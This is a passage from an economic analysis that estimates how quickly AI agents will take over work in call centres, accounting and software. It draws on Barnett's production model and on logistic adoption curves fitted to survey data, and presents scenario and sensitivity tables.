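Firms will work harder to remove frictions if the reward is large. Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, estimated how much the American economy would grow if AI could do all remote work. Barnett had an AI model classify the tasks in O*NET and found that people could do 34 per cent of them remotely. But the five most important tasks could all be done remotely in only 13 per cent of occupations. Most occupations therefore include at least one important task that an agent can't do remotely.

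Barnett's model combines remote work, R, with other work, N, to give total output, Y:

Y = A[αR^ρ + (1 − α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here α is the remote share, 0.34, and A is a constant. The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other. In Barnett's pessimistic case σ is 0.5, so ρ is −1. Even unlimited remote work then raises output to only 1/0.66, or about 1.5, times its old level, because the other work becomes the bottleneck. If half of the displaced remote workers move into other work, output reaches about 1.9 times its old level, which is roughly the doubling Barnett reports. In the optimistic case σ is 10, and a hundredfold increase in remote work raises output about thirtyfold before anyone changes jobs. Barnett considers growth of more than tenfold the more likely outcome.

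The optimistic case relies heavily on the pandemic, when about a third of American workers began working from home and output fell less than many economists had expected. But the tasks they did from home were the ones easiest to do there, and government spending supported the economy. The elasticity could also fall as remote work becomes abundant. Accounting firms could use a lot of free remote labour, but builders would still need bricklayers, and further growth would increasingly depend on them. A third of the workforce moving home is weak evidence for the effects of a thousandfold increase in remote labour. The pessimistic figure isn't a firm lower limit either, because Barnett took it from research on food.

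Barnett's calculation assumes that remote work has already been automated, so it doesn't estimate when that will happen. It also estimates gains to the whole economy, while companies decide based on their own savings. Even if the total gain would be huge, thousands of firms could each see too little benefit to reorganise this year.

### Three scenarios

For a share of firms that rises from s₁ to s₂ in T years towards a ceiling of 100 per cent, the logistic curve gives

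r = [ln(s₂/(1 − s₂)) − ln(s₁/(1 − s₁))] / T

Both Census series imply an r of about 0.5. McKinsey's data imply about 0.7 for large organisations and about zero for smaller ones, or roughly 0.3 combined if large organisations made up the same 36 per cent of respondents in both years. These rates describe how many firms use AI, not how much work they give it, but they cover nearly the same range as the three scenarios below.

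The scenarios are this report's own calculations, not published forecasts. If frictions are the same as in offshoring, the growth rate r is 0.25 and going from 10 to 90 per cent of the ceiling takes about 18 years. That falls to about nine years if frictions are partly removed (r = 0.5) and about six if they are mostly removed (r = 0.75).

The starting points for mid-2026 are McKinsey's shares of organisations scaling agents: 9 per cent for call centres (using its figure for service operations), 5 per cent for accounting (using its figure for corporate finance) and 10 per cent for software. The calculation treats these organisations as having handed over all the work they ever will, and the others as having handed over none. The ceilings, meaning the shares of work that agents will eventually do, are guesses: 70 per cent for call centres, because some customers will insist on a person; 60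 per cent for accounting, because people must review and sign the work; and 80 per cent for software, because tests make checking easier.

| Scenario | Work | Share of all work done by agents, mid-2031 | Reaches half its ceiling | Reaches 90% of its ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frictions as in offshoring | Call centres | 18% | 2035 | 2044 |
| | Accounting | 9% | 2038 | 2047 |
| | Software | 22% | 2035 | 2044 |
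| Frictions partly removed | Call centres | 38% | 2031 | 2035 |
| | Accounting | 23% | 2032 | 2036 |
| | Software | 46% | 2030 | 2035 |
| Frictions mostly removed | Call centres | 57% | 2029 | 2032 |
| | Accounting | 41% | 2030 | 2033 |
| | Software | 66% | 2029 | 2032 |

The middle scenario seems the best guess for call centres and software, because agents remove the limits on hiring but not the need to specify and check the work. Accounting will probably fall between the slow and middle scenarios, because its work is spread over many small firms, where the use of agents has hardly grown, and a full trial can take a year. Software has the best chance of following the fast scenario, at least for work that programmers can test automatically.

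Which assumption matters most depends on how far ahead one looks. The next table starts from the middle scenario for call centres and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Range tried | Agents' share in mid-2031 | Agents' share in mid-2041 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (r) | 0.25 to 0.75 | 18% to 57% | 57% to 70% |
| Share of the ceiling reached by mid-2026 | 2% to 18% | 14% to 51% | 68% to 70% |
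| Ceiling | 40% to 90% | 22% to 49% | 40% to 89% |

Over five years, the estimate depends most on the speed and almost as much on the starting point, which could easily be too high. If organisations scaling agents have so far handed over only about a quarter of the work they eventually will, the starting point is really near 2 per cent, and every date for call centres in the middle scenario is about three years later. Over 15 years, the ceiling matters far more than either, and neither the surveys nor the offshoring record can establish what it is.

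The value of r can also change during the period. Adoption could follow the slow curve for several years and then the fast one if a better model suddenly makes it worthwhile to hand over a whole chain of steps.

Call centre employment offers an early test. If demand stays flat and each hour of work given to agents saves an hour of labour, headcount should fall by about 1.9 per cent a year until mid-2028 in the slow scenario, 4.7 per cent in the middle one and 8.5 per cent in the fast one. Worldwide headcount has fallen by roughly 2.2 per cent a year since the end of 2023, which looks like the slow scenario. But if customers' demand for help is growing by 3 per cent a year, headcount would fall by only 1.8 per cent a year in the middle scenario, so headcount alone isn't yet enough to distinguish the two.
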